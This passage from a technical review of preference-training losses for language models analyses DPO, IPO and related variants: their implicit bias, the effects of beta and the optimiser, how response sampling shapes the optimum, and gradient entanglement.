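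Preference training of a language model violates the assumptions of the strongly convex bound. A network's loss isn't convex. The network also has far more parameters than there are training pairs, so the loss has no curvature in many directions. These flat directions wouldn't matter in a linear model, where gradient flow moves only along combinations of the fixed pair directions, but in a network the pair directions change with the parameters. DPO's curvature also approaches zero as training succeeds. At $\beta=0.1$, the second derivative of its loss with respect to the margin is 0.0025 at a margin of zero and about 5,500 times smaller at a margin of 100. Finally, $\varepsilon$ isn't small for DPO and IPO, because the magnitude of IPO's weight grows without limit as the margin increases, and DPO runs reach large margins.

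Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing one copy's weights. For a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach solutions separated by a barrier, meaning the loss rises along the straight line between them. Making the same change 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. The distance between the copies grew during training, but not exponentially, contrary to the linearised theory.

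Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which is encouraging because preference training starts from one. But stability varied between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes reduced it in language models. The two copies were also trained with the same loss, so nothing kept pushing them apart after the initial change, whereas two different preference losses push the runs apart at every step.

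### Equal distances, unequal changes in the policy

Even an exact value for the distance $D$ wouldn't determine how much the policies differ. Consider a policy with parameters $\theta$ and another with parameters $\theta+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small, and write $g$ for the gradient of a response's log-probability. Expanding the KL divergence between them in powers of $\delta$ gives a first-order term of $-\mathbb{E}[g\cdot\delta]$. This is zero, because probabilities always sum to one and so $g$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The second-order term remains:

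$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[(g\cdot\delta)^2\right],\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[g\,g^\top\right]$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information. To this order, the divergence is half the average squared change in the responses' log-probabilities, so a change of parameters affects the divergence only by changing those log-probabilities.

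For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the log-odds of the first are $10p+0.1q$, where the parameters $p$ and $q$ both start at zero. Raising $p$ by 0.1 adds 1 to the log-odds and moves the first response's probability from 50% to 73%, a KL divergence of 0.12. Raising $q$ by 0.1 moves the probability only to 50.25%, a divergence of about 0.00001. The two parameter changes are the same size, but the first produces nearly 10,000 times as much KL divergence.

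The effect also depends on the probabilities the policy already assigns. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a response with a probability of 99.9% gives a divergence of about 0.0004. Two runs can therefore have very different margins on a well-learned pair and still behave almost identically on that prompt. Conversely, a difference that leaves every log-probability on the training prompts unchanged may alter the responses to other prompts, because each prompt has its own Fisher matrix.

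Kwok and colleagues found that copies of an image classifier had higher loss barriers between them when they ended further apart in parameter space. In fine-tuned language models, they found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height.

### A published bound on the gradient difference

A paper on a variant of DPO contains a bound of just this kind. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, introduce a loss called P²O that takes $K$ steps on each batch before moving to the next. It multiplies each response's scaled log-ratio by $\rho$, the response's current probability divided by its probability before the first of those steps. To limit how far the policy moves on one batch, the loss clips $\rho$ to between $1-r$ and $1+r$. If no gradient is longer than $G$, they write, then

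$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{P²O}}(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\rVert^2\le K r^2G^2$$

With their settings of $K=3$ and $r=0.15$, the root-mean-square difference could be as large as $0.26\,G$. If DPO's gradient has length $G$, the angle between the two gradients could then be up to 15 degrees. If DPO's gradient has shrunk to a quarter of $G$, the P²O gradient could be zero or point the opposite way. The bound is therefore weakest late in training, when gradients are usually small.

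It also compares the two gradients at the same parameters. To draw conclusions about the trained policies, one would have to combine it with a bound such as Grönwall's, and then with the Fisher information.

The bound is doubtful. Liu and colleagues assert it inside a convergence proof without deriving it, and another equation in the paper conflicts with it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses to the reference, as before. While clipping is inactive, differentiating the loss, including $\rho$, gives the chosen gradient an extra factor of $\rho(1+a)$ and the rejected one an extra factor of $\rho(1+b)$. Liu and colleagues note that these factors are close to 1 while the policy is near the reference. But on a pair with $a=-10$ and $b=-30$, the factors are −9 and −29 on the first of the $K$ steps, where $\rho=1$, so the preference term makes the chosen response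 less probable and the rejected one more probable. The factors don't depend on $r$, so narrowing the clipping range to almost nothing wouldn't bring the gradient close to DPO's, although the bound implies that it would. A factor turns negative when its log-ratio falls below −1, which only requires each token of a 50-token response to become about 2% less probable.

The experiments also show that the bound is a poor guide to how a run will behave. Going from three steps per batch to five raises the bound only from $0.26\,G$ to $0.34\,G$, but in tests on the small language model GPT-2, the same change made accuracy collapse and raised the KL divergence from the reference from less than 1 to more than 60. In a comparison on dialogue preferences, the average divergence from the reference per token was 1.125 for DPO and 0.871 for P²O. These figures don't measure the divergence between the two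 policies, which could be at similar distances from the reference but in different directions.

### Where long training leads

In a linear model, we can follow two losses to their end points. Suppose the log-probability of a response is $\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features, minus a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. The normalising term cancels in the margin. If we measure $\theta$ from the reference policy, each pair's margin is exactly $v_i\cdot\theta$, where the pair direction $v_i$ is the fixed difference between the two responses' features. DPO then becomes logistic regression, and IPO becomes least squares with a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for every pair.

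The data are *separable* if some $\theta$ makes every margin positive. DPO's loss then has no finite minimum, since scaling up such a $\theta$ always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the parameters nevertheless settle on a definite direction. For logistic regression,

$$\theta(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$, unrelated to the ratio above, stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the *maximum-margin* direction, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of $\theta$. Nothing in the loss asks for this direction, which is why researchers call the preference for it an *implicit bias*. It comes from the loss's exponential tail. As $\theta$ grows, the pairs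 with the smallest margins keep exponentially more weight than the rest, so in the end they alone determine the direction. A survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), states the same result for gradient flow.

The squared loss reaches its minimum at finite parameter values. When several parameter vectors minimise it, gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest of them, as Soudry and colleagues note.

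Suppose two pairs have directions $(1,0)$ and $(3,1)$. Both losses first move along the sum, $(4,1)$, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. The maximum-margin solution is the shortest $\theta$ with $\theta_1\ge1$ and $3\theta_1+\theta_2\ge1$, which is $(1,0)$. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's loss is lowest when both margins equal 5, so $\theta_1=5$ and $3\theta_1+\theta_2=5$. IPO therefore ends at $(5,-10)$, in the direction $(1,-2)$. The two end directions have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, an angle of 63 degrees.

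Solving the two gradient flows shows when the runs part. Here IPO's loss is rescaled so that both runs start at the same speed:

| Time | DPO's $\theta$ | IPO's $\theta$ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.8, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.3) | 0.9997 |
| 100 | (8.8, 1.7) | (2.1, −0.4) | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | (23.9, 2.4) | (3.7, −5.8) | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | (45.9, 2.4) | (5.0, −10.0) | 0.40 |
| Limit | direction (1, 0) | (5, −10) | 0.45 |

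Most of the turning happens in the IPO run. The second pair quickly gets close to its target, and the first pair's margin then rises slowly while the second's is kept from rising too, which requires a negative $\theta_2$. Nothing in the DPO loss holds the second margin down, so it grows to about three times the first.

The two policies' margins have the same sign on both training pairs, but not on every new pair. On a pair with direction $(1,1)$, DPO's margin at time 10,000 is 48 and IPO's is −5, so DPO has raised the probability of the first response relative to the second, while IPO has lowered it. At time 100 both margins were still positive.

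Conservative DPO ends in the same direction as IPO here, although its formula is very close to DPO's. With 10% smoothing, its weight is zero at a margin of 22, so it converges to $(22,-44)$, which is in the direction $(1,-2)$. Any amount of smoothing gives the same direction, because every loss in this family that has its minimum at a finite positive margin brings both pairs to that margin. The turn is slow, however, and near the end point the remaining distance takes about 8,400 units of time to halve. The hinge loss ends near $(10,0.8)$, within five degrees of DPO's final direction.

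### Tails, contradictory labels and early stopping

In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020), Ji, Dudík and colleagues extended the theory to convex losses that decrease towards zero without reaching it. They compared gradient descent with the parameters that minimise the loss within a length limit, as that limit grows. If either converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. The direction that a long run approaches can then be determined from the loss and the data, without simulating the run.

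Any two losses with exponential tails lead to the same maximum-margin direction, however different they are at small margins. Changing beta therefore leaves DPO's final direction unchanged in the linear model with separable data. A loss that falls off only as a power of the margin can lead to a different direction. On the two pairs above, a loss with tail $1/m$ would settle along $(1,0.08)$, which is close to the maximum-margin direction, but Ji and colleagues construct datasets on which such losses end with a far smaller margin than the maximum. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction between tails that fall faster than any power and heavier tails in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved convergence to the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses with the faster-falling tails.

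Separability can fail when labels contradict each other. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes two regimes for logistic loss. On separable data, the parameters converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, and when the average loss is strongly convex, they converge to a single finite point. Ji and colleagues show that when a dataset combines the two, gradient descent converges to a finite point in the directions where the data conflict and diverges in the rest.

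Contradictory labels can bring DPO and IPO closer together. If we add to the example a pair with direction $(0,1)$ and the same pair with its labels reversed, DPO's direction still tends to $(1,0)$, but IPO now ends at about $(2.1,-0.5)$. The cosine similarity between them rises from 0.45 to 0.98 because the contradictory labels penalise any large value of $\theta_2$, which had separated the two runs.

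These results describe the limit of long training. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\log t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as increasing the length of the parameter vector while slowly rotating it. In the example, DPO is 3 degrees from its final direction at time 10,000 and 2 degrees away at 100,000. It would come within 1 degree at about 100 million. Ji and colleagues leave open what happens when training stops early, as it usually does in preference training. Soudry and colleagues also point out that replacing gradient descent with Adam changes the implicit bias.

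### When different losses reach the same direction

The example depends on a conflict between the two pairs. If their directions were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both losses would end along $(1,1)$. In *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020) proved that this agreement is typical for linear models with random Gaussian features and enough parameters. In high enough dimensions, every training example is usually a *support vector*, meaning that its margin equals the smallest in the training set. The maximum-margin solution then gives all examples the same margin, as least squares does, so the two solutions coincide.

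We can see this by giving each pair a feature of its own. Let the directions be $(1,0,k,0)$ and $(3,1,0,k)$, where $k$ is the size of each pair's own feature. The shortest $\theta$ that gives both pairs a margin of 1 is then a combination of the two directions with coefficients proportional to $7+k^2$ and $k^2-2$. When $k\ge\sqrt2$, neither coefficient is negative, so this $\theta$ is also the maximum-margin solution. At $k=1.5$, DPO and IPO end in exactly the same direction, even though the pair directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.48.

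Muthukumar and colleagues show that, for features with no preferred direction, all $n$ examples are support vectors with probability at least $1-2/n$ if the number of features exceeds $10\,n\ln n+n-1$. For a preference dataset of 60,000 pairs, this threshold is about 6.7 million features, far fewer than the number of parameters in a large language model. In their simulations, the effect also appeared more readily than their more general condition predicts.

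The number of parameters may be a poor guide, though, because what matters is how many directions the pairs use to a substantial degree, and that may be far smaller. Gaussian features with no preferred direction are the most favourable case. In a language model, pair directions have much in common, for instance when many chosen responses share a style. Xu and colleagues note that training with low-rank adapters also confines the gradients to a shared low-dimensional subspace.

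If two losses end training with $\theta$ pointing in the same direction, linear classifiers trained with them make the same yes-or-no decisions, but policies can still differ because their probabilities also depend on the length of $\theta$. At $k=1.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, IPO stops with both margins at 5, while DPO's margins keep growing. So if the reference policy gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one, the IPO policy can still rank the rejected response higher after the DPO policy has reversed the order.

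## What beta, the optimiser and the source of responses change

Runs that use the same loss formula can also produce different policies. Beta and the optimiser affect the steps that training takes on a given set of pairs, and changing the responses changes the pairs. If any of these differ when two losses are compared, a difference between the resulting policies may not be due to the loss.

### Beta's two roles

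DPO's pair weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, contains beta twice. The first beta scales the step, and the one inside the sigmoid determines how soon the weight fades as the margin $m$ grows. The weight is half its starting value when $\beta m=\log 3$, which is a margin of 11 at $\beta=0.1$ and 110 at $\beta=0.01$. A smaller beta therefore gives each pair a smaller starting weight that fades more slowly as the margin grows.

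Practitioners usually expect a smaller beta to let the policy move further from the reference. Kruzhilov argues that at a fixed learning rate this holds only down to a point. Suppose a pair stops moving once its weight falls below some threshold $\kappa$, which stands for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting the weight equal to $\kappa$ and solving for the margin gives

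$$m_{\text{stop}}=\frac1\beta\log\!\left(\frac\beta\kappa-1\right)$$

If $\beta\le2\kappa$, even the starting weight of $\beta/2$ is too small for training to begin. The stopping margin is largest at $\beta\approx4.6\,\kappa$ and shrinks for larger $\beta$.

To test this, Kruzhilov trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts a multiple of each batch's gradient without rescaling it. The table shows part of the sweep, with the formula's predictions for $\kappa=0.0006$:

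| Beta | KL from reference, per token | Mean margin on held-out pairs | Predicted stopping margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 |

The rise and fall is clear, and it contradicts the idea that beta alone controls the distance from the reference. The formula roughly predicts the shape but not the size. Kruzhilov treats it as a ceiling for a single pair and fits the mean margin with an extra factor of about 0.35. The value of $\kappa$ comes from the same sweep, so the fit isn't an independent test. According to the formula, the run at $\beta=0.001$ should never have started, but it moved as far from the reference as a run with a beta between 0.01 and 0.02.

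Kruzhilov's correction is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta m}}{2}$$

The pair weight becomes $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at one half for every beta, so beta now controls only how quickly the weight falls as $m$ grows. The optimum is the same as before. As beta approaches zero, the loss becomes $-m/2$ and the weight stays at one half.

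Under SGD, training on the corrected loss with learning rate $\beta\eta$ takes exactly the same steps as training on ordinary DPO with learning rate $\eta$. Kruzhilov therefore presents the corrected loss as a cleaner parameterisation and doesn't claim that it trains better models. Eight paired runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference on two instruction-following benchmarks, although eight pairs are too few to reliably detect a small difference.

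### The same loss curve, a different policy

The linear model from the previous section shows what beta does to the whole path. There, each margin is $v_i\cdot\theta$, with $\theta$ measured from the reference. Writing $\varphi=\beta\theta$ turns DPO's gradient flow with learning rate $\eta$ into

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=\eta\beta^2\,\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(-v_i\cdot\varphi)\,v_i$$

Beta and the learning rate now appear only as $\eta\beta^2$. Two DPO runs with the same $\eta\beta^2$ have identical loss curves and weight updates in the same direction, but the run with half the beta has an update twice as long. For small updates, KL divergence grows with the square of the update's length, so the policy from that run has about four times the KL divergence from the reference.

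The same substitution in IPO gives $\eta\,\frac1N\sum_i(1-2v_i\cdot\varphi)\,v_i$, which does not contain beta. With the learning rate unchanged, halving beta doubles the length of IPO's update at every moment. In DPO, this requires quadrupling the learning rate as well as halving beta. A sweep over beta at a fixed learning rate is therefore a different experiment for IPO than for DPO.

Something similar happens in real networks. Kruzhilov trained pairs of DPO runs with the same value of $\eta\beta$, which makes their first steps equally long. On UltraFeedback with betas of 0.01 and 0.02, the validation losses differed by at most 0.005 from the end of the first epoch onward. But after six epochs, the KL divergences from the reference were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses, the two policies' length-corrected win rates differed by about 14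 percentage points.

With $\eta\beta$ held fixed, the linear model predicts a KL ratio of at most 4 when beta doubles and 9 when it triples. On UltraFeedback, doubling beta gave ratios between 2.9 and 4.1, and tripling it with a three-billion-parameter Ministral model gave ratios between 6 and 8. On HelpSteer3, doubling beta gave a ratio of about 10, but one of the two divergences was below 0.01, so sampling error may have distorted the ratio. On HH-RLHF, the third preference dataset, even the loss curves differed.

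### What Adam cancels

Most preference training uses Adam instead of SGD, which hides much of this dependence on scale. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, $M$ for the gradient $G$ and $S$ for its square, and divides one by the square root of the other:

$$M\leftarrow\rho_1M+(1-\rho_1)\,G,\qquad S\leftarrow\rho_2S+(1-\rho_2)\,G^2,\qquad \Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat S}+\epsilon}$$

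The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If we multiply the loss by a constant $c$, $\hat M$ grows by a factor of $c$ and $\sqrt{\hat S}$ does too. The step becomes

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat M}{\sqrt{\hat S}+\epsilon/c}$$

so apart from its effect on $\epsilon$, the constant cancels. At $\beta=0.1$, IPO's first gradient is 200 times as long as DPO's, but with Adam and the same learning rate their first steps are practically identical. On that step $\hat M=G$ and $\sqrt{\hat S}=|G|$, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by the learning rate, up or down. Adam's step therefore doesn't generally follow the pair direction, even for DPO. For example, a pair direction of $(3,1)$ gives a first step along $(1,1)$.

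Changing the relative weights of the pairs generally still changes Adam's step. Suppose two pairs have gradient directions $(3,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Equal weights give the sum $(2,2)$, while weights of 1 and 4 give $(-1,5)$. Multiplying either sum by 200 does not change Adam's steps, but Adam's first step is along $(1,1)$ for the first sum and along $(-1,1)$ for the second. These steps are 90 degrees apart, although the gradients are only 56 degrees apart. Adam can also remove the effect of a change in weights. If the pair directions were $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that the pairs shared no parameters, both sets of weights would give a first step along $(1,1)$.

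Adam's constant $\epsilon$ matters only when beta is extremely small. Kruzhilov estimates that it halves Adam's first steps at a beta of about $7\times10^{-7}$ for the Qwen3 model and $10^{-5}$ for a Mamba-2 model, and that these thresholds fall as gradients grow during training. In Adam runs on UltraFeedback, policies trained with a beta of $10^{-6}$ or less barely changed from the reference, while those trained with a beta of 0.001 clearly learned. Beta is usually between 0.01 and 0.2, far above these thresholds.

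A more practical concern is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a fixed length, often 1, before Adam uses it. If DPO's first gradient had length 0.5, IPO's would have length 100. Clipping at 1 would leave DPO's gradient unchanged and shorten IPO's to 1. As long as IPO's gradients stayed above the limit, clipping would give every batch's gradient the same length, which in effect changes the relative weights of the pairs.

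Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero, whatever the loss. If the training code adds this pull to the gradient, multiplying the loss by a constant changes how strong the decay is relative to the loss gradient. AdamW, the version most people use, applies the decay separately after Adam's division, so the constant still cancels. With a typical coefficient of 0.01, the decay moves a parameter of size 0.02 by only one five-thousandth of a full Adam step.

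A difference between two runs can be attributed to the loss only if both use the same starting model, reference policy, batches and optimiser, and clipping doesn't affect just one of them. The same beta has different effects in different losses, so it is fairer to tune beta and the learning rate separately for each loss, or to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference. The comparison also requires repeated seeds, because changing the seed alone can rotate the weight update.

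### Other responses, another direction

Changing the responses in the dataset can change the direction of the full-batch gradient even at the first step, where the DPO and IPO gradients point in exactly the same direction. Suppose a policy has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with one adjustable score. If A is preferred to B in every pair, the gradient lies along $(1,-1,0)$. If A is preferred to C in every pair, it lies along $(1,0,-1)$. The cosine similarity between these two gradients is 0.5 for either loss, whereas the DPO and IPO gradients on the same dataset have a cosine similarity of 1.

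Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how one DPO step changes a response's log-probability, ignoring the effect of other responses through shared parameters. The change is proportional to how often the response appears in the data and to the gap between how often it wins and how often the current policy implies it should. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons and the policy implies 50%, its log-probability rises, and it rises twice as much if the response appears twice as often.

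A response that never appears gets no gradient in this calculation, but its probability may still change in a real model. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the probability of a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose noticeably.

The preference data also limit how fully the loss determines the policy. If responses A and B appear in the pairs but C never does, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Policies that give the three responses probabilities of (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.90) therefore have the same loss, and both may be optimal. The RLHF objective, from which DPO is derived, has a single optimum because its KL penalty covers every response.

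### How sampling moves the optimum

A loss's optimal policy can depend on how responses are sampled, even when every response has some chance of appearing. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the sampling if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* examines judges with any pattern of preferences, mainly for IPO. IPO's optimum depends on each response's average win rate against the sampled responses.

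Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A beats both rivals. If the three responses appear equally often, however, B has the higher average win rate, 63% against A's 57%, because it beats C so heavily. (Each average counts a response's comparisons with itself as ties.) If 80% of the sampled responses are B and the other two make up 10% each, A's average is 59% and B's is 54%. With a uniform reference and a regularisation strength of 0.1 in both losses, the optimal policies are:

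| Share of A, B and C in the sample | IPO's probabilities | DPO's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | A 34%, B 64%, C 2% | A 5%, B 95%, C about 0% |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | A 62%, B 37%, C about 0% | A 90%, B 10%, C about 0% |

DPO's column comes from solving for its optimum numerically. DPO gives the more extreme policy in both rows, but the two losses agree on which response is best, and the change of sample reverses their answer. This agreement holds for any preferences. Let $\mu_j$ be the share of response $j$ in the sample, $P_{ij}$ the probability that judges prefer $i$ to $j$, and $m_{ij}$ the margin of $i$ over $j$. At DPO's optimum, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero, which means

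$$\sum_j\mu_j\,\sigma(\beta m_{ij})=\sum_j\mu_jP_{ij}$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate that determines IPO's optimum. The left-hand side increases with the log-ratio of the policy's probability of response $i$ to the reference's, and it is the same function for every response. DPO and IPO therefore rank the responses by log-ratio in the same order, provided they use the same sample and can represent any policy.

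*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no single sampling distribution makes IPO favour the overall winner under every pattern of preferences. For any particular pattern with an overall winner, though, some distribution makes IPO favour that winner. Sampling does not change the order of the responses if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition, but the example above does not.

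Even when the ranking of responses stays the same, the sample can change how concentrated IPO's optimum is. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and both beat C 99% of the time. If C makes up 80% of the sample and A and B 10% each, A and B have nearly equal average win rates, and with the same settings as before, A gets about 60% of their combined probability. If A and B make up 40% each, A gets 83%. Replacing poor responses with good ones can therefore make a policy less varied, even with the same loss function.

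### When the policy supplies its own data

Developers often generate new preference pairs from the current policy and train again, sometimes with an updated reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this as a loop in which each round's IPO optimum helps determine the next round's samples and reference policy.

If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy may never settle. Suppose each response beats the next 70% of the time, the reference policy stays uniform and IPO's regularisation strength is 0.1. The paper's condition then implies that the policy keeps oscillating if more than about 87% of the sampled responses come from the current policy and the rest from a uniform distribution. If preferences are instead strictly ordered and satisfy strong transitivity, replacing the reference with the current policy every round drives the probability of the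 best response towards 1.

The paper checks these results on preference patterns built from human ratings of four responses per prompt. Stronger feedback produced larger oscillations on the 118 cyclic patterns and less varied policies on the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. These simulations repeatedly apply the formula for the optimum instead of training a language model, so they leave out the effects of shared parameters and of training that stops before reaching the optimum.

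### Stable and moving targets

DPO usually trains on fixed responses, while PPO generates new ones during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, tested whether this difference appears in the gradients. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with each method and recorded the finished model's answers to a separate set of prompts. At earlier checkpoints, they computed the dot product of the training loss's gradient and the gradient of the negative log-probability of those final answers. A positive value means a small training step at that checkpoint would make the final answers more probable.

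The dot product stayed clearly positive throughout training for DPO, but stayed near zero and slightly negative for PPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO follows stable targets, as supervised learning does, while PPO's targets keep changing as it explores.

The DPO result is easier to accept than the PPO one. Under the measurement's first-order approximation, the dot products add up to the total change in the final answers' log-probability. If they were negative throughout, PPO would have made its own final answers less probable, which would be odd because those answers consist of the finished model's most probable tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out Adam, and that omission could explain the discrepancy. They also removed batches with unusually large gradients, and keeping those batches changed DPO's curve considerably.

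Wang and colleagues split the DPO gradient into *positive learning*, which raises the chosen response's log-probability, and *negative learning*, which lowers the rejected one's. Early in training, positive learning moved the model towards its final answers and negative learning moved it away from them. Negative learning began to move the model towards those answers at around step 3,500, and positive learning moved it away from them after about step 5,500. The reversal disappeared when the prompts came from the training data. They take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the chosen responses.

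The component that opposes the final answers was still useful, since removing negative learning from the first 3,000 steps, or positive learning after step 6,000, lowered win rates or made training unstable. Pairs with larger DPO weights didn't consistently contribute more to the final answers, so Wang and colleagues interpret the weight as a guard against overfitting rather than a reward signal. In PPO, positive learning consistently moved the model towards its final answers, while negative learning offset this movement. The top third of tokens by weight opposed the final answers most strongly, but leaving them out also reduced performance.

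These results led to "controlled DPO", which multiplies the chosen log-ratio by $1-\lambda$ and the rejected one by $\lambda$, and raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training. When $\lambda=\frac12$, this is ordinary DPO with half the beta. At any other value, the step no longer points along the pair direction. Over five seeds, average win rates against the model before preference training rose from 76.7% to 79.9% on Pythia, from 72.1% to 87.9% on a small Qwen3 model and from 67.7% to 69.5% on Llama-3-8B. These differences are large compared with the variation between seeds. However, controlled DPO has two extra settings that set when the shift starts and ends, and Wang and colleagues report the best values they found.

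The DPO and PPO runs differed in their loss, source of responses and reward signal, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made PPO's targets move. Running DPO on freshly generated pairs, using the same reward model to choose the winner, would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

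## Where the probability goes when the margin grows

The margin is the change in the chosen response's log-probability minus the change in the rejected response's, so it can grow without the chosen response becoming more probable. Both responses can lose probability to a third one that never appears in the data.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with No 60% of the time, Never 30% and Yes 10%. The dataset has a single pair, with No as the chosen response and Never as the rejected one. If each answer has its own adjustable score, DPO raises the score of No, lowers the score of Never by the same amount and leaves the score of Yes unchanged. But in a network the responses share parameters. In an extreme case, the model has only one adjustable number, and each answer's score is that number multiplied by a measure of how negative the answer is: 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes. Training can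 then favour No over Never only by lowering that number, which favours Yes even more.

| | Margin | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Separate scores | 3 | 94.2% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| One shared number | 3 | 1.5% | 0.04% | 98.5% |

In the shared model, the probability of "No" rises to 60.4% at a margin of 0.14 and then falls. Every loss of the form $f(m)$ gives the same probabilities when the margin reaches 3. Switching from DPO to IPO wouldn't help, because IPO's target margin of 5 is further along the same path.

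### Gradient entanglement

Yuan and colleagues worked out when the two probabilities move together. A step with learning rate $\eta$ and pair weight $w$ changes the parameters by $\eta w(g_c-g_r)$. To first order, each log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that step:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\approx\eta w\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\approx\eta w\left(g_c\cdot g_r-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

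They call this *gradient entanglement*, because the change in each response's probability depends on the gradient of the other. With a positive weight, the chosen response's probability rises if $g_c\cdot g_r$ is below $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, and the rejected response's probability falls if $g_c\cdot g_r$ is below $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$. If the dot product lies between the two squared lengths, both probabilities fall when the rejected gradient is longer and rise when the chosen gradient is longer. The dot product can't exceed both squared lengths, so the chosen response's probability never falls while the rejected one's rises.

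In the one-number model, $g_c$ and $g_r$ start at −0.1 and 0.9. Their product is −0.09, which is below $g_c^2=0.01$, so the probability of No rises. At a margin of 3, they are 1.97 and 2.97, and their product of 5.9 exceeds $g_c^2=3.9$, so the probabilities of both answers fall.

The probabilities of both responses fall when the cosine similarity of $g_c$ and $g_r$ exceeds $\lVert g_c\rVert/\lVert g_r\rVert$. If the rejected gradient is 25% longer, the threshold is 0.8. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient is often longer, which would make it common for both probabilities to fall.

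The condition doesn't depend on the pair weight. At the same parameters, DPO, R-DPO, IPO and the hinge loss therefore all raise the chosen response's probability or all lower it, as long as their weights are positive. The size of the change can differ between losses.

If a loss weights the chosen response's gradient by $A$ and the rejected response's by $B$, the chosen response's probability rises when $g_c\cdot g_r<(A/B)\lVert g_c\rVert^2$, and the rejected response's probability falls when $g_c\cdot g_r<(B/A)\lVert g_r\rVert^2$. Raising $A/B$ makes the first condition easier to satisfy and the second harder. In SimPO, $A/B$ is the rejected response's length divided by the chosen one's. Yuan and colleagues propose setting $A/B$ to $\lVert g_r\rVert/\lVert g_c\rVert$, which satisfies both conditions whatever the angle between the gradients.

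GPT-2 was trained to label the sentiment of short texts to test what makes the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses similar. The two responses in a pair differed only in the word "positive" or "negative", and in some pairs both continued with the same ending, such as "sentiment based on my judgement". The chosen response's log-probability rose only when the response was a single word, and it fell further with the longer ending. The gradients for the contrasting words had a negative dot product, while those for the shared words were strongly aligned.

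The formula didn't fit this experiment exactly. The chosen responses with shared endings became less probable even though the measured dot products hadn't crossed the threshold, a mismatch Yuan and colleagues attributed to the first-order approximation. The formula fit better in a later test in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the chosen responses became slightly more probable and then less probable, and $\lVert g_c\rVert^2-g_c\cdot g_r$ went from positive to negative.

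### Likelihood displacement

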